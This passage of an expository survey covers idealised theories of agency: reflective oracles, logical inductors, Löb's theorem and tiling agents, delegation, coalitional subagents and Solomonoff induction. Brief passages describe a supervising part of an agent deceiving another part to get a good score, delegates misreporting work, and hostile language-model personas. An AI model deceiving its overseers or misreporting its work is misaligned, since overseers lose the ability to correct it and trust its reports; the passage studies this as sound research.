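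Both outcomes are examples of what Meulemans and colleagues call a *subjective embedded equilibrium*, in which each player's strategy is best according to that player's own beliefs and those beliefs correctly predict what happens. Their main theorem is that in repeated games where everyone sees all the moves, these agents come arbitrarily close to such an equilibrium. If the agents do not treat their own actions as evidence about others, the theorem reduces to Kalai and Lehrer's result.

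The theorem assumes a grain of truth about the whole universe, including the agent itself, and a grain of uncertainty about every action. To provide the grain of truth, Meulemans and colleagues extend reflective oracles and construct an alternative, the *reflective universal inductor*, a predictor that the programs among its own hypotheses can consult. They prove that it exists, but its hypotheses include every computable universe, so by Putnam's argument no program can compute it.

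They argue that a preference for short programs favours cooperation, because describing two identical agents takes about half as many bits as describing two different ones. They also prove that a Solomonoff-style prior always contains some connection between an agent and its environment, but this connection may be too weak to pass a threshold like the one in the table.

The agents also have to follow evidential decision theory. Meulemans and colleagues chose it partly because it makes new forms of cooperation possible and partly because it suits current AI models, which estimate conditional probabilities. Anyone who thinks a choice should depend only on what it causes will reject the first reason, because cooperating does not cause the copy to cooperate. Evidential reasoning also produced joint AIXI's bad advice about the second electrician.

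### What a logical inductor adds

A logical inductor needs no oracle to assign probabilities to what programs will do, even if those programs use its prices. Suppose the joiner shows heads exactly when today's market price of "the joiner shows heads today" is below 50 cents. A reflective oracle would answer at random in this case. In the market, the price tends to 50 cents because of a property called paradox resistance.

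Kusum compares the *calibration* of the two methods. A forecaster is calibrated if, for example, about 70% of the events given a probability near 70% actually happen. Kusum's reflective predictor becomes calibrated on every sequence, for any range of probabilities that it uses often enough. A logical inductor's average error is guaranteed to keep returning close to zero, but it is only guaranteed to stay there if the inductor receives the outcomes soon enough. Kusum's predictor receives each outcome before it makes the next forecast, whereas a logical inductor may wait a long time for a proof.

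Calibrated forecasts do not determine how Ruth should play. Although the price is close to 50 cents, she could win every evening by computing the exact price and showing heads whenever it is below 50 cents. No trader can exploit the joiner's rule this way, because trades must change gradually with the price. If the joiner realised what Ruth was doing, he could reverse his rule, and the market would learn to price his new behaviour just as well.

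The criterion also leaves open which equilibrium the players reach. Suppose Ruth and the joiner agree to use the front stairs every day if the market's price for a certain statement on day 1 is above 50 cents, and the back stairs otherwise. Changing a logical inductor's prices on finitely many days leaves it a logical inductor, so the first-day price could be set to either 90 cents or 10 cents. They would use the front stairs in the first case and the back stairs in the second. Either way, the inductor learns to predict them correctly, and neither gains by being the only one to switch stairs.

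Bargaining raises the same problem. Suppose Ruth and the joiner can share a $1,000 bonus if their demands add up to no more than $1,000, and otherwise get nothing. An even split is an equilibrium, but so is $900 for him and $100 for her. He might try to get the $900 by committing in advance to refuse anything less. A logical inductor can learn to predict whether he will keep this commitment, but its definition does not determine whether he should make it or how Ruth should respond. Bounded rational inductive agents do choose actions, but their folk theorem also allows many outcomes.

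### Which objection survives

Reflective oracles largely resolve the objection from omission for AIXI, because they let an agent's hypotheses include other agents like itself and define what each of them does. The objection still applies to logical induction, which can represent what other agents do but has no rule for responding to them.

The objection from resources also still applies. The general solutions to the grain-of-truth problem rely on oracles or predictors that no program can compute, and the known approximation to a reflective oracle gives no indication of when its answers are reliable. Logical inductors are computable but far too slow to use.

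The objection from generality would remain even with faster computers. In different theories, the outcome can depend on the choice of oracle, the prior or a few early prices. Some of this freedom is harmless, since a theory of agency need not predict which side of the road people drive on. Whether agents keep cooperating or keep defecting matters more, because it affects how well all of them do. Meulemans and colleagues give a precise condition for cooperation in one game between copies, so the objection no longer applies to that case. It still applies to Ruth and the joiner, who are not copies and want different shares of the bonus.

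## Delegation and cooperation among an agent's parts

Ruth cannot do the wiring herself, so she puts a colleague in charge of it. Delegation means giving a task to another agent, to a later self or to a part of oneself. A theory of delegation has to represent four things:

- *The task.* "Get the wiring through its inspection" and "make the wiring safe" are different tasks, because a careless inspector might pass unsafe wiring.
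- *The delegate's ability.* Ruth's colleague can supervise an electrician but can't rewire a fuse box.
- *The grounds for trust.* Ruth can't foresee every decision her colleague will make. If she could, she would only need someone to carry out a list.
- *Correction.* She needs a way to notice mistakes, change her instructions and take the job back.

*Embedded Agency* treats an agent's later self as a delegate because, for an agent inside the world, its future self is another part of the environment. For example, someone driving to a new city plans the route in advance but leaves the details to their later self. The survey uses the term *Vingean reflection* for this kind of trust, where an agent relies on its later self to pursue its goals without predicting exactly what that self will do. Standard decision theory can't model this trust because it assumes that an agent knows every consequence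 of its beliefs. Such an agent can't know that its later self will choose the best action without also knowing which action that is.

### Proving that a successor is sound

Suppose a machine acts only when it can prove from its axioms that an action is safe, and it must decide whether to build a faster successor with the same axioms and rule. It can't check the successor's future decisions one by one, so it looks for a general proof that whatever the successor proves is true. This requires proving, for every statement X, that if X has a proof from those axioms, then X is true.

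Löb's theorem prevents a machine with consistent axioms from proving that everything its successor proves will be true. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) states the theorem this way: any system at least as strong as Peano arithmetic that proves "if X has a proof, then X" also proves X. Let X be "1 + 1 = 3". If the machine could prove that a proof of "1 + 1 = 3" would make it true, it could also prove that 1 + 1 = 3, so its axioms would be inconsistent. Researchers call this the *Löbian obstacle*. According to LessWrong, the wider problem is called *tiling agents* because an agent that builds similar or better versions of itself, which do the same in turn, repeats like a tile on a floor.

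The machine can approve a successor with weaker axioms, because a stronger system can often prove a weaker one sound. But if every generation must give up one level of strength, a machine that starts with ten levels of axioms has none left after ten generations. In 2013 Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff found two ways to build an endless sequence of agents that avoids this decline. Each agent can justify switching on the next, and their power to prove things never falls below a chosen minimum.

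The mathematician Nik Weaver discusses these constructions in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) and points out that general permission to delegate is harder to justify than permission for one particular action. One way around this is to let the second agent search for proofs but not act. The first agent can then check each proof itself, but it must also be present to take every action.

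An agent could instead trust its later self without any proof, but then it may put things off forever. Suppose Ruth has to order paint, and any day will do. Each morning she trusts herself to order it tomorrow. No single day proves her wrong, because there is always another tomorrow, but she never orders the paint. *Embedded Agency* calls this the *procrastination paradox*.

Löb's theorem also causes problems for the standard logics of knowledge and belief that game theorists, computer scientists and philosophers use to model agents. These logics typically assume that an agent believes whatever follows from its beliefs, believes that it has these beliefs, and believes every theorem of the logic. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several of them become inconsistent once they allow sentences that refer to themselves, and proposes two replacements that avoid the problem.

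The machine might instead only test its successor. Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Self-Improvement Problem* that no test that always finishes can approve every improved successor and reject all the others. For any test that always finishes, someone can write a successor that runs the test on itself and then makes the verdict wrong, by failing at its task if the test approves it and succeeding if the test rejects it.

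A cautious test can still reject every bad successor if it also rejects some good ones. A test can also answer a limited question exactly, such as which of 50 candidates scores best within an hour. But Moser and colleagues construct a series of successors that improve on a limited score at every step while getting worse at the real task.

Whether these results matter in practice depends on how much of itself an agent can replace. A commenter on the forum post *seeking collaborators* suggests assuming that the top level of an AI's learning algorithm stays fixed while the rest becomes more capable. The system then never has to approve a replacement for that level, so it may be easier to prove that the system behaves well.

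### Trust in later beliefs

Löb's theorem concerns proof, and Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that it doesn't carry over to probabilistic reasoning. Garrabrant and colleagues give an example of what an agent can achieve without proving itself sound. They prove that a logical inductor's current price for a statement approaches the price it expects to give later.

For example, suppose the market assigns equal probability to a statement's price being 90 cents or 30 cents in a year, so the expected price is 60 cents. If the statement costs 50 cents today, a trader can buy a share and also sell, for 60 cents, a promise to pay whatever the statement costs in a year. After a year, the trader sells the share and uses the money to keep the promise, so it makes 10 cents whatever the price is then. A logical inductor can't keep offering such opportunities.

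A further theorem covers *self-trust*. Roughly, for any statement φ and probability p,

P_now(φ, given that P_later(φ) > p) ≥ p

Suppose a conjecture costs 40 cents today. The inductor's current probability for the conjecture, conditional on the price later being above 95 cents, is at least about 95%. So if "the later price will be above 95 cents" costs 20 cents today, then "the conjecture is true and its later price will be above 95 cents" costs at least about 19 cents. Like the inductor's other guarantees, this holds for sequences of statements in the long run.

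Paradoxical statements are an exception. Let φ be "the later price of this statement will be below 50 cents". Conditional on the later price being exactly 50 cents, φ is false, so the inductor gives it a probability near zero. Conditional only on the price being extremely close to 50 cents, it could fall on either side, so the inductor gives φ a probability of about 50%. The exact theorem allows for this by using a gradual threshold instead of a sharp one.

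These theorems apply to beliefs, not goals. In August Ruth will know better how long the painting takes, so she should defer to the estimate she expects to have then. She may also be tired in August and willing to leave the back room unpainted. Self-trust gives her no reason to let her August self make that choice, because a market's prices don't represent preferences.

The theorems compare one market's prices on two days, so they also don't cover a different agent or a successor with a redesigned algorithm. A logical inductor can learn to follow someone else's forecasts if a fast program can read them and a trader can profit by copying them. But it has to base that trust on the forecaster's record, and even a perfect record of forecasts doesn't show what the forecaster would do with Ruth's budget.

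### From trusted beliefs to trusted choices

In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) define one agent as trusting another if, given the chance, it would not prefer to modify the other. By this definition, Ruth distrusts her August self if she would rather pay the painters for the back room now so that she can't cancel the job later. The definition applies equally to trust in a colleague. Whether one agent trusts another depends on which modifications are possible.

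The agents in their theorems follow *updateless decision theory*, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009. Such an agent takes the action it would have wanted to commit to before it observed anything. One version chooses a single plan that covers every situation. If the results depend only on the agent's outward behaviour, this version gains nothing by modifying itself, because it could have put the same behaviour into the plan. But the plan leaves its later self nothing to decide, so the agent hardly delegates.

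Another version chooses each response separately, so its choices may be poorly coordinated. Suppose an agent has to choose between a red and a green button twice, and forgets its first choice before making the second. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for red both times and nothing otherwise. If it thinks there is an 80% chance that its other press is red, it expects $4 from pressing red and $2 from pressing green. It therefore presses red twice and gets $5 when it could have had $10, so it would benefit from modifying itself.

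Demski and colleagues exclude such cases by assumption. They then prove that the agent has no preference for modifying itself, even if it knows only that its later choices will follow the same rule, not what they will be. This is the kind of trust Ruth needs, but the theorem depends on strong assumptions. Each modification can change only one response. The agent must also value its later choice at least as highly as it would if it already knew which choice was best. They compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move.

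Demski and colleagues would like a similar theorem for agents with limited computing time, but logical induction doesn't yet provide what such a theorem needs. An updateless agent relies on its earliest beliefs, and a logical inductor's early prices can be almost anything. The agent would also need a probability for each possible state of its own beliefs, but a full description of a day's prices is far longer than any statement the market prices that day. Sam Eisenstat has proposed extra consistency rules for these long statements. Demski and colleagues conjecture that rules of this kind, together with others, would be enough to prove the theorem.

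### How traders affect one another

The traders in a logical inductor are its parts. A trader can buy, sell or do nothing, but it can't instruct another trader or take over another's budget. Its wealth is a rough measure of its ability and provides a kind of correction, since a trader that keeps losing money has less to bet. But the algorithm doesn't represent tasks or one trader's reasons for relying on another, and a lasting hierarchy would form only if the traders' programs happened to produce one.

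Participants in the original discussion thought a lot of structure might arise anyway. Traders can bet on statements about the market, including what other traders will do, and one trader can mediate between two others.

For example, suppose one trader follows only the statement "the shelves arrive by 10 August" and another follows only "the volunteers start on 12 August". The volunteers can't start without the shelves. After bad news about the shelves, the first trader pushes the price of the first statement down to 40 cents, while the price of the second is still 60. A third trader, which trades only on how the two statements are related, buys a share in the first and sells a share in the second. It makes at least 20 cents whatever happens. Its trades also push the second statement's price down, so news about the shelves changes a price that the first trader doesn't follow.

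This division of labour is useful, but no trader delegated anything. The shelving trader did not bring in the mediator, can't give it instructions and may have no representation of it. The market would meet the logical induction criterion just as well if a single trader did every task.

Traders can also make themselves hard to predict. One participant imagined a trader that does the opposite of what the market expects whenever the market becomes too confident. Suppose it buys a full share when the price of "this trader will buy more than half a share today" is below 85 cents, nothing when the price is above 95 cents, and a gradually decreasing amount in between. It buys half a share at 90 cents, so the statement is true exactly when its price is below 90 cents. By paradox resistance, the price approaches 90 cents and never settles closer to certainty, even though the trader follows a very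 simple rule. Prices therefore show only imprecisely what the traders are doing.

The same participant reported a suggestion from Garrabrant that would give a sharper view. Each trader would see the others' trades before they happened and make its own trades depend on them. This would require finding a fixed point, a set of trades that fits every trader's rule. Suppose trader A buys 1 share plus half of whatever B buys, and B buys 2 shares minus half of whatever A buys. The only trades that fit both rules are 1.6 shares for A and 1.2 for B.

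With this change, a trader could deal with a particular partner, for instance by buying only as much as the partner buys. That is closer to an agreement than anything in the present market. But if two traders each match the other, any equal amounts, including zero, satisfy both rules, so a further rule would have to determine whether they cooperate. If each trader's rule is to buy one share more than the other, no amounts satisfy both rules unless trade sizes are limited. The suggestion is still informal and includes no new criterion or theorem.

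### How much of a goal to hand over

Another participant in the discussion proposed that an agent can delegate only as much of a goal as the delegate can handle. Suppose two volunteers can move 2,000 books a day, and Ruth tells them to move 10,000 by tonight. They can't do it, but they can misreport how many they moved. The runner who fixed her chance of winning too high likewise had to distort another belief.

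An agent can also go wrong by giving a part too little of its goal. *Embedded Agency* gives the example of a house-building agent that creates a part to build the stairs. If that part cares only about stairs, it may put them where they spoil the house, but giving it the agent's whole goal creates a second house-builder inside the first and makes the task no simpler. Ideally, the part would care about stairs only as they fit into houses, but nobody has a general method for building such a part.

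It's also hard to give a part a task without giving it a reason to merely convince the rest of the agent that the task is done. The survey describes an agent with one part that forms beliefs and another that uses those beliefs to judge how well it is doing. If the second part becomes much more capable, it may find that deceiving the first is the easiest way to get a good result. Correction therefore fails if it depends on the supervising part being smarter than the part it supervises. The survey recommends designs that still work when some parts become far more capable than others.

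### Representing beliefs that conflict

Several researchers have tried to describe the structure inside a mind directly, starting with how its beliefs fit together. In *Probabilistic Dependency Graphs* (2020), Oliver Richardson and Joseph Halpern introduced a graph with a node for each variable and arrows between nodes. Each arrow gives probabilities for one variable given others, and different arrows may disagree. The more common Bayesian network always represents a single consistent set of probabilities, so its user has to settle every conflict before drawing it.

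Suppose the supplier's website gives a 90% chance that the shelves will arrive on time and the driver gives 50%. Ruth can put both figures in the graph. The graph's degree of inconsistency is the smallest possible total mismatch, measured by relative entropy, between a single probability and all the figures. If she trusts both sources equally, the best single probability is 75%, with a total mismatch of about 0.32 bits.

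Ruth doesn't have to adopt the 75%. Perhaps the website's figure is for "leaves the warehouse" and the driver's is for "reaches the library". If she had kept only the 75%, she would have lost the figures that showed something was wrong. Richardson and Halpern describe a similar confusion over two meanings of "gun" in a question about the law. They suggest that computation may be better used to notice the conflict and look up the actual law.

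A graph can represent a conflict, but it has no mechanism for deciding whether to investigate it, and its arrows don't gain or lose influence according to their accuracy, as traders do. Measuring the conflict can also take a great deal of computation. *Inference for Probabilistic Dependency Graphs* (2023) proves that even approximating a graph's inconsistency sufficiently closely is "#P-hard", meaning at least as hard as counting all the solutions to a logic puzzle. Nobody knows a polynomial-time method for counting them.

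*Belief webs*, an informal proposal, combines this tolerance of conflict with ideas from Garrabrant induction and active inference. Dependency graphs and Garrabrant induction both have two layers, one of beliefs and one of the arrows or traders that connect them. The proposal treats arrows and traders as early versions of concepts. When the front half of a cat appears round a corner, for example, the concept "cat" lets a person predict what will appear next. But people also build concepts out of other concepts, and arrows can't connect other arrows, nor can traders buy shares in other traders. A belief web would allow as many layers as necessary.

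One commenter doubted that more layers are needed, because traders can already reason about statements that describe the market. The proposal also leaves open what would make a belief about a high-level concept true. A trader can be more or less profitable but not true or false, and a concept modelled on one would have the same problem.

Goals in a belief web come from *drives*, which pull the probability of some outcome upwards, while evidence holds other beliefs in place. The web settles where these forces balance. Even a very small drive can move a self-fulfilling belief, such as the runner's belief that they will train, because evidence doesn't hold it in place. A perfectly rational agent would be the limiting case where the drives shrink towards zero and stop distorting its other beliefs.

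On this account, delegating to a later self is much like acting. If Ruth decides in June to order carpets in July, her belief that she will do so comes true only if she still remembers and accepts the decision in July. The account also allows for inner conflict, since what people expect themselves to do depends on their habits and old fears as well as on what they think would be best.

A belief web can also settle on a bad forecast. When Ruth published forecasts of whether enough volunteers would come, those below 50% drifted towards zero. A slight upward pull on a forecast near zero would not raise it past 50%, so the web would stay near zero, even though a forecast of 100% would also have fulfilled itself. FixDT escapes such traps, but only by searching over all the self-fulfilling beliefs, and belief webs were meant to avoid that search.

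The proposal suggests that an agent might be a closely connected region of a larger web, and might trust changes from inside that region more than changes from outside it. The difference between a part of the agent and an outside helper would then be a matter of degree. So far there is no measure of this trust and no equation for how the forces balance.

### Coalitions of subagents

The AI researcher Richard Ngo describes an agent as a group of cooperating subagents, each with its own aims, instead of a single set of beliefs and goals. He calls this *coalitional agency*. The subagents could make joint decisions through markets, auctions and votes. For instance, they might bet on when the shelves will arrive, bid for control of the next hour's work and vote on whether to reopen late. The smallest subagents would have very limited jobs, such as picking up a cup in the next second.

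Ngo mainly argues that parts of a capable agent may think in different concepts. Suppose Ruth produces a clever schedule, and the joiner says it will fail but can't point to a wrong entry in the spreadsheet. If Ruth considers only objections stated in the spreadsheet's terms, she loses what he has learned from twenty earlier jobs. In a coalition, he has a say without first having to translate his experience into those terms.

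Oesterheld and colleagues' auction among hypotheses precisely models one part of delegation. It favors capable hypotheses and corrects errors, since hypotheses that overestimate the reward they will earn lose wealth. But the winner controls only one round and cannot pass part of the job to another hypothesis.

*Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (Lee, Kondor and Ngo, 2025) formalises when every member gains by joining a group. Each member is a probability distribution over outcomes, which represents both what it predicts and what it favours. Its score for an outcome is the logarithm of the probability it gives that outcome. The group combines its members' distributions into one, and a member benefits if its expected score is higher under the group's distribution than under its own.

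Suppose two subagents, A and B, have to choose which room to finish first. Both strongly favour the reading room but have different second choices. The table compares averaging their probabilities for each room with multiplying them. The second method then takes the square root of each product and rescales the results to add up to 1.

| Distribution | Reading room | Children's room | Archive | A's expected score | B's expected score |
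|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | 90% | 9% | 1% | −0.52 | −0.77 |
| B alone | 90% | 1% | 9% | −0.77 | −0.52 |
| Average | 90% | 5% | 5% | −0.64 | −0.64 |
| Product | 93.8% | 3.1% | 3.1% | −0.46 | −0.46 |

Both do better under the product than alone because the product shifts probability towards the room they both prefer. Averaging makes both worse off because it has the same effect as picking one at random to decide, and each loses more when the other decides than it gains when it decides itself. Lee and colleagues prove that averaging can never make some members better off without making another worse off.

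Multiplying also fails when there are only two outcomes. If one subagent gives the reading room 90% and another gives it 60%, the combined figure is about 79%, so the second subagent gains but the first loses. With three or more outcomes, every subagent can gain, but for some groups no choice of weights achieves this.

However, A could achieve the gain in the table without a partner. If A became certain of the reading room, its score would be −0.15, better than any score it gets from the group. The theory measures whether joining improves on a member's present distribution, not whether the member could do better in some other way.

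The theory also covers only a single moment and treats the members' weights as given. It leaves out how members would bargain over their weights, delegate tasks to each other or remove a member that performs badly. Even if a member benefits from joining a group, that member's own parts may not, so a part's trust in the member doesn't automatically extend to the group.

Lee and colleagues apply their results to language models, which can take on different personas. In their model, encouraging a helpful persona also brings out a hostile opposite. For small changes, deliberately bringing out the hostile persona and then suppressing it reduces misbehaviour more than strengthening the helpful one alone. This suggests a way to correct a conflicting part, although someone outside the language model has to do the correcting.

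### Whether agents need subagents

One critic of coalitional agency argues that subagents matter only to the extent that they help an agent form accurate beliefs and achieve its goals. A simple chess engine can search ahead and score positions with a fixed formula, without any parts with their own aims. A computable approximation of AIXI learned to play several games while keeping its beliefs completely separate from its rewards. These examples show that useful agents can work without subagents, at least on narrow tasks.

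The critic also expects conflict between parts to disappear as an agent improves. The Portuguese man o' war looks like a jellyfish but is a colony of small animals with specialised jobs. They work together so closely that an observer can predict the colony's behaviour by treating it as a single animal. If evolution or training favours agents that achieve their goals, it should turn most subagents into parts that cooperate this closely.

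The critic also objects that coalitions are unstable, because members may agree to let one of them, chosen at random, make all the decisions. Ngo replies that this loses the benefits of compromise. Suppose each of two members values its own plan at 10, the other's plan at 0 and a compromise at 8. A randomly chosen leader gives each member 5 on average, so both should prefer the compromise. He concedes that coalitions can collapse into dictatorships, as countries sometimes do, but thinks those that avoid this tend to win out.

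Ngo also accepts that coalitions and AIXI-like agents would behave alike if both were close enough to perfect. A chess program that calculates far enough ahead can ignore ordinary rules of thumb. He thinks agents that make plans in the real world are nowhere near that point. Until they get there, he thinks, they do better if their parts can object to a plan that seems good in theory. The critic answers that a coalition is then just one way of building something that acts roughly like an agent with beliefs and goals. Ngo replies that nobody knows what "roughly" means here, because existing theories of such agents don't explain how an agent learns new concepts.

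The critic later doubted that Bayesian reasoning is a complete theory of intelligence. He also saw more merit in using experts that predict only part of the world, of which Garrabrant induction is an extreme example, but he was still not convinced that agents are coalitions. The example of the man o' war supports his view where the parts' interests already coincide. It doesn't support his view in the case of Ruth's joiner, whose objection is useful because he sees the job differently from her.

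More examples are unlikely to settle the dispute, because some capable agents clearly have subagents and others clearly do not. Ngo himself says that coalitional agency needs much more mathematics. He suggests asking what structure subagents would agree on if they could bargain over it, and under what conditions. A theorem that answered this would provide the kind of condition needed to answer the objection from generality, but nobody has proved one.

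## What an idealised theory can be expected to explain

Solomonoff and Garrabrant induction both leave out limited time, choice, other agents and delegation. Their defenders can admit this and still deny that it is a fault. They usually argue that nobody proposed either theory as a description of a working agent.

### The case for an ideal

Garrabrant and colleagues write that logical inductors "are not intended for practical use". They compare their algorithm to Solomonoff's theory rather than to belief propagation, a fast approximation method for Bayesian networks.

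Many "ensemble methods" in machine learning follow Solomonoff's recipe of rewarding accurate experts and penalising complicated ones, and they often predict well. Garrabrant and colleagues hope their market will lead to similar methods for logical uncertainty. They also expect that engineers who can relate their shortcuts to a method that works in principle will build more reliable systems. Finally, they suggest that economists could use a logical inductor in models that now assume a reasoner who knows every consequence of its beliefs.

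The paper also suggests a practical experiment in which someone picks a narrow subject and a set of very fast traders, then looks for roughly stable prices by gradient descent, which improves a solution through many small adjustments. It leaves open whether this would work well.

Yudkowsky gives a more general argument for studying reasoners with unlimited computing power. He argues that if we couldn't solve a problem even with such power, we don't yet understand what we are trying to do. His example is chess. In the 1830s Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play it. Around 1950 Claude Shannon explained how a machine could play perfectly by searching every possible game, and estimated that there were about 10^120 of them. He also explained how a machine could play fairly well by looking only a few moves ahead.

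Put together, the defence runs as follows:

1. An ideal shows what good reasoning aims at.
2. We can judge practical methods by how close they come to the ideal.
3. Whatever the ideal leaves out is therefore a detail that engineers can add later.

### Knowing the aim

A method that needs unlimited computing power can define an aim clearly and still give no help in reaching it. One reader of Yudkowsky's dialogue uses sorting as an example. To put 20 books in alphabetical order, a program could try every possible order until it found the right one. There are about 2.4 quintillion orders, so at a million a second this might take 77,000 years. Speeding up that program would not lead anyone to a standard method, which sorts small groups of books and then merges them, and needs fewer than 70 comparisons.

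Another reader replies that the wasteful program is still an advance on having no program. It is, though a smaller advance than Shannon's. A third reader divides the path to a working method into five stages: a method that needs infinite computing power, one that needs an absurdly large but finite amount, one that needs a computer the size of the universe, one that needs far more power than we have, and one that we can run. Solomonoff reached the first stage, while Shannon described both a finite method and one that people could soon run.

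An ideal can also leave out part of the aim. For more than fifty years astronomers knew that Mercury's orbit did not quite fit Newton's theory. When Einstein's general relativity accounted for the difference in 1915, physicists treated these old observations as strong new support for it. Solomonoff induction cannot represent such an event, because it gives weight to every computable hypothesis from the start and so never adds a new one. Garrabrant and colleagues say that a logical inductor does a little better, since it keeps finding new patterns in old data. But it finds them by working through all efficient programs, which does not explain how a physicist comes up with a theory. Both ideals use a complete list in place of thinking of good hypotheses, which is a large part of good reasoning.

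### When a limit is a good guide

Some Bayesians hold that the ideal policy is to use Solomonoff induction and then choose whatever has the highest expected value, because no other method can beat this given infinite computing power. Critics answer that this does not determine which program to run on any finite computer, however large.

Suppose Ruth has two programs for putting her forty tasks in order. One tries orders at random and keeps the best so far. The other starts with a sensible order, improves it by swapping tasks, and occasionally starts again from a random one. Both will find the best order given unlimited time, but only the second is likely to find a good one in an hour. Their identical results in the limit give no reason to prefer the second. Ngo's defence of subagents relied on the same point, that two designs can give the same results in the limit and very different ones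 before it.

One defender of the ideal imagines a finite computer large enough to simulate our physical universe. On that computer, brute force would predict as well as the ideal for all practical purposes, unless the world contained other agents with equally large computers. This exception covers much of what the theories' critics care about. If Ruth and the joiner both get computers a thousand times faster, they may be no closer to predicting each other at matching pennies, because each must also predict a thousand times more thinking.

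The same exchange produced a better way to compare methods. Two programs count as equally good if each can match the other with at most polynomially more computing power, while a real advance in intelligence should save an exponential amount. This test ignores incidental differences, such as a programming language with a built-in function that runs twice as fast, but it still distinguishes the two ways of sorting books, which an infinite limit cannot do.

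Some idealisations in physics work very well because we know how their errors behave. The textbook formula for the time of one pendulum swing assumes that the pendulum swings through a tiny angle. For wider swings, the true time is longer by a fraction of about θ²/16, where θ is the largest angle from the vertical, in radians. A clock designed with the simple formula would lose about 41 seconds a day if its pendulum swung 5 degrees to each side, and about 11 minutes a day if it swung 20 degrees. A clockmaker can calculate the size and direction of this error, which shrinks smoothly to zero as the swing narrows.

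Whether a theory can safely leave something out depends on the question it is used to answer. The textbook pendulum formula also ignores friction, which hardly affects the time of a swing. But a pendulum without friction never stops, so the formula wrongly implies that a clock needs no weight to keep it going.

Some of what Solomonoff induction leaves out makes little difference to its conclusions. If the data come from a computable source that doesn't react to the forecasts, a predictor that falls slightly short of the ideal mixture will on average do only slightly worse. Limited computing time is different. The theory cannot explain how to decide what to think about, because it assumes unlimited time, which would leave nothing to gain from deciding. Delegation is a mixed case, because unlimited attention would remove some reasons for it but not others. Someone who can't do electrical work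 would no longer need a colleague to supervise the wiring, but would still need an electrician to do it.

### Measuring the distance from the ideal

Li and Teng come closest to supplying a correction like the clockmaker's. Their bounds, which depend on a predictor's average extra log loss η, also apply to retraining. Suppose an engineer retrains a predictor on a new task and mixes in some old data to prevent forgetting. If a tenth of the mixture is new, imperfect training can worsen performance by an amount proportional to 10η on the new task and about 1.1η on the old ones. If half is new, both figures are 2η. The ideal is useful here because it lets the engineer quantify the trade-off between learning the new task and forgetting the old ones.

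The engineer has to know η to apply the bounds. Someone who has chosen a computable mixture can estimate it, but nobody can compute how well M itself would have done. A low training loss doesn't determine η, since the lowest possible loss might be lower. The problem is worse for logical inductors, because their convergence times have no computable bound and nobody has proved a result like Li and Teng's for a market that only approximates a logical inductor.

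It is also unclear which ideal to measure methods against. In 1997 Solomonoff called algorithmic probability "a kind of 'gold standard'" for systems that learn from data. Sterkenburg objects that every computable predictor is an approximation to Solomonoff induction for some choice of universal machine and limits. For example, one can design a universal machine that runs only the rule "the supplier will be late 90% of the time, whatever happens" until its programs exceed a certain length. A version of Solomonoff induction that stops at that length is then identical to the rule. Calling a method an approximation to Solomonoff induction is therefore no recommendation unless someone has already fixed the machine, and the theory gives no reason to choose one machine over another.

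Sterkenburg thinks the only advice left is to include as many hypotheses as possible, and doubts that anyone needed so much mathematics to reach it. He would rather researchers studied the assumptions that every practical method must make. Li and Teng's results show that he goes a little too far, because once a researcher has picked a mixture for other reasons, its distance from a trained predictor is a definite quantity with proven consequences. But this supports a weaker claim than the one in the general defence. Researchers can use the theory to measure how far a method is from a chosen ideal, but they have to choose that ideal on other grounds.

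### Signs that a theory will be useful

An elegant theory can be of little use. Markov decision processes model choices in which what happens next depends only on the present situation and the action taken. They are much less general than AIXI, but have probably been far more useful. Many video games fit the model exactly, and the restriction allowed researchers to invent efficient algorithms. Some of these also work tolerably well on robots, which fit the model only roughly.

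One sign of a useful theory is that arbitrary choices in its definitions make no difference. For example, changing the number of symbols or adding a second tape does not change which functions Turing machines can compute, and very different definitions of computation turned out to be equivalent. Solomonoff induction is less robust, since the choice of universal Turing machine can alter early forecasts without limit. This effect fades for a passive predictor, but may be permanent for AIXI. Garrabrant induction works with different kinds of trader and can be applied to subjects other than logic, but its prices at any finite time depend on an arbitrary list of traders.

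A useful theory should also get only slightly worse when its assumptions are slightly wrong. If the source of the data is not computable, Solomonoff induction loses its guarantee about squared errors but still does nearly as well as any given computable predictor. Logical induction can fail much more abruptly. Suppose the deductive process mistakenly outputs a single statement that contradicts earlier ones. No world is then consistent with everything it has output, so none counts as plausible. The criterion counts a trader's gains only in plausible worlds, so from that day no trader can gain anything, and every possible market, however absurd its prices, qualifies as a logical inductor. If Ruth enters one task twice with different lengths, she notices the clash and deletes one of the entries, but the deductive process has no way to withdraw a statement.

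It also helps if a system can learn the details that the theory leaves unspecified. Both frameworks do well here, though only Solomonoff induction has a bound on the total prediction error made while learning.

The last sign is more controversial. Nearly all modern machine learning improves a system through small adjustments, each of which slightly reduces its errors. This is hard to do with a computer program, because changing one character usually breaks it. But training a neural network to predict the next symbol is a good substitute for Solomonoff induction's search through programs. Some researchers see no such substitute for logical induction, so they doubt it will matter much to working systems. Garrabrant and colleagues suggest finding prices by gradient descent, which is a partial answer because prices can move in small steps, but it doesn't explain how to improve the traders.

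### Networks trained on random programs

If trained networks do approximate Solomonoff induction, the theory may explain something about real systems. Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Universal Predictors*, tested whether networks can learn to approximate it. A network that predicted the output of a universal machine fed with coin tosses as well as possible would make the same forecasts as M (after rescaling). This would take unlimited data, a large enough network and programs that may run for ever, so they used a limited version:

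1. Generate a random program in a small language with seven instructions, and run it for at most 1,000 steps.
2. Show its output to the network one symbol at a time, up to 256 symbols, and have the network give probabilities for the next.
3. Adjust the network to reduce its log loss, and repeat. Each network trained on 500,000 batches of 128 strings, or 64 million strings.

They compared five types of network in three sizes. Since nobody can compute M's forecasts, they ran a separate test on a simpler source, where the chance of a 1 depends on a varying number of recent bits and the best possible forecasts are computable. The largest transformer, the type of network behind current language models, matched these forecasts almost exactly. So did the largest LSTM, an older type that reads one symbol at a time and updates a memory. This is good evidence that a network can learn to behave like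 a Bayesian mixture without anyone programming it to.

The match did not extend to longer strings. On strings of 1,024 symbols, four times the training length, the transformers failed and the LSTMs did best. Solomonoff induction does not have this weakness, because its guarantees cover streams of any length.

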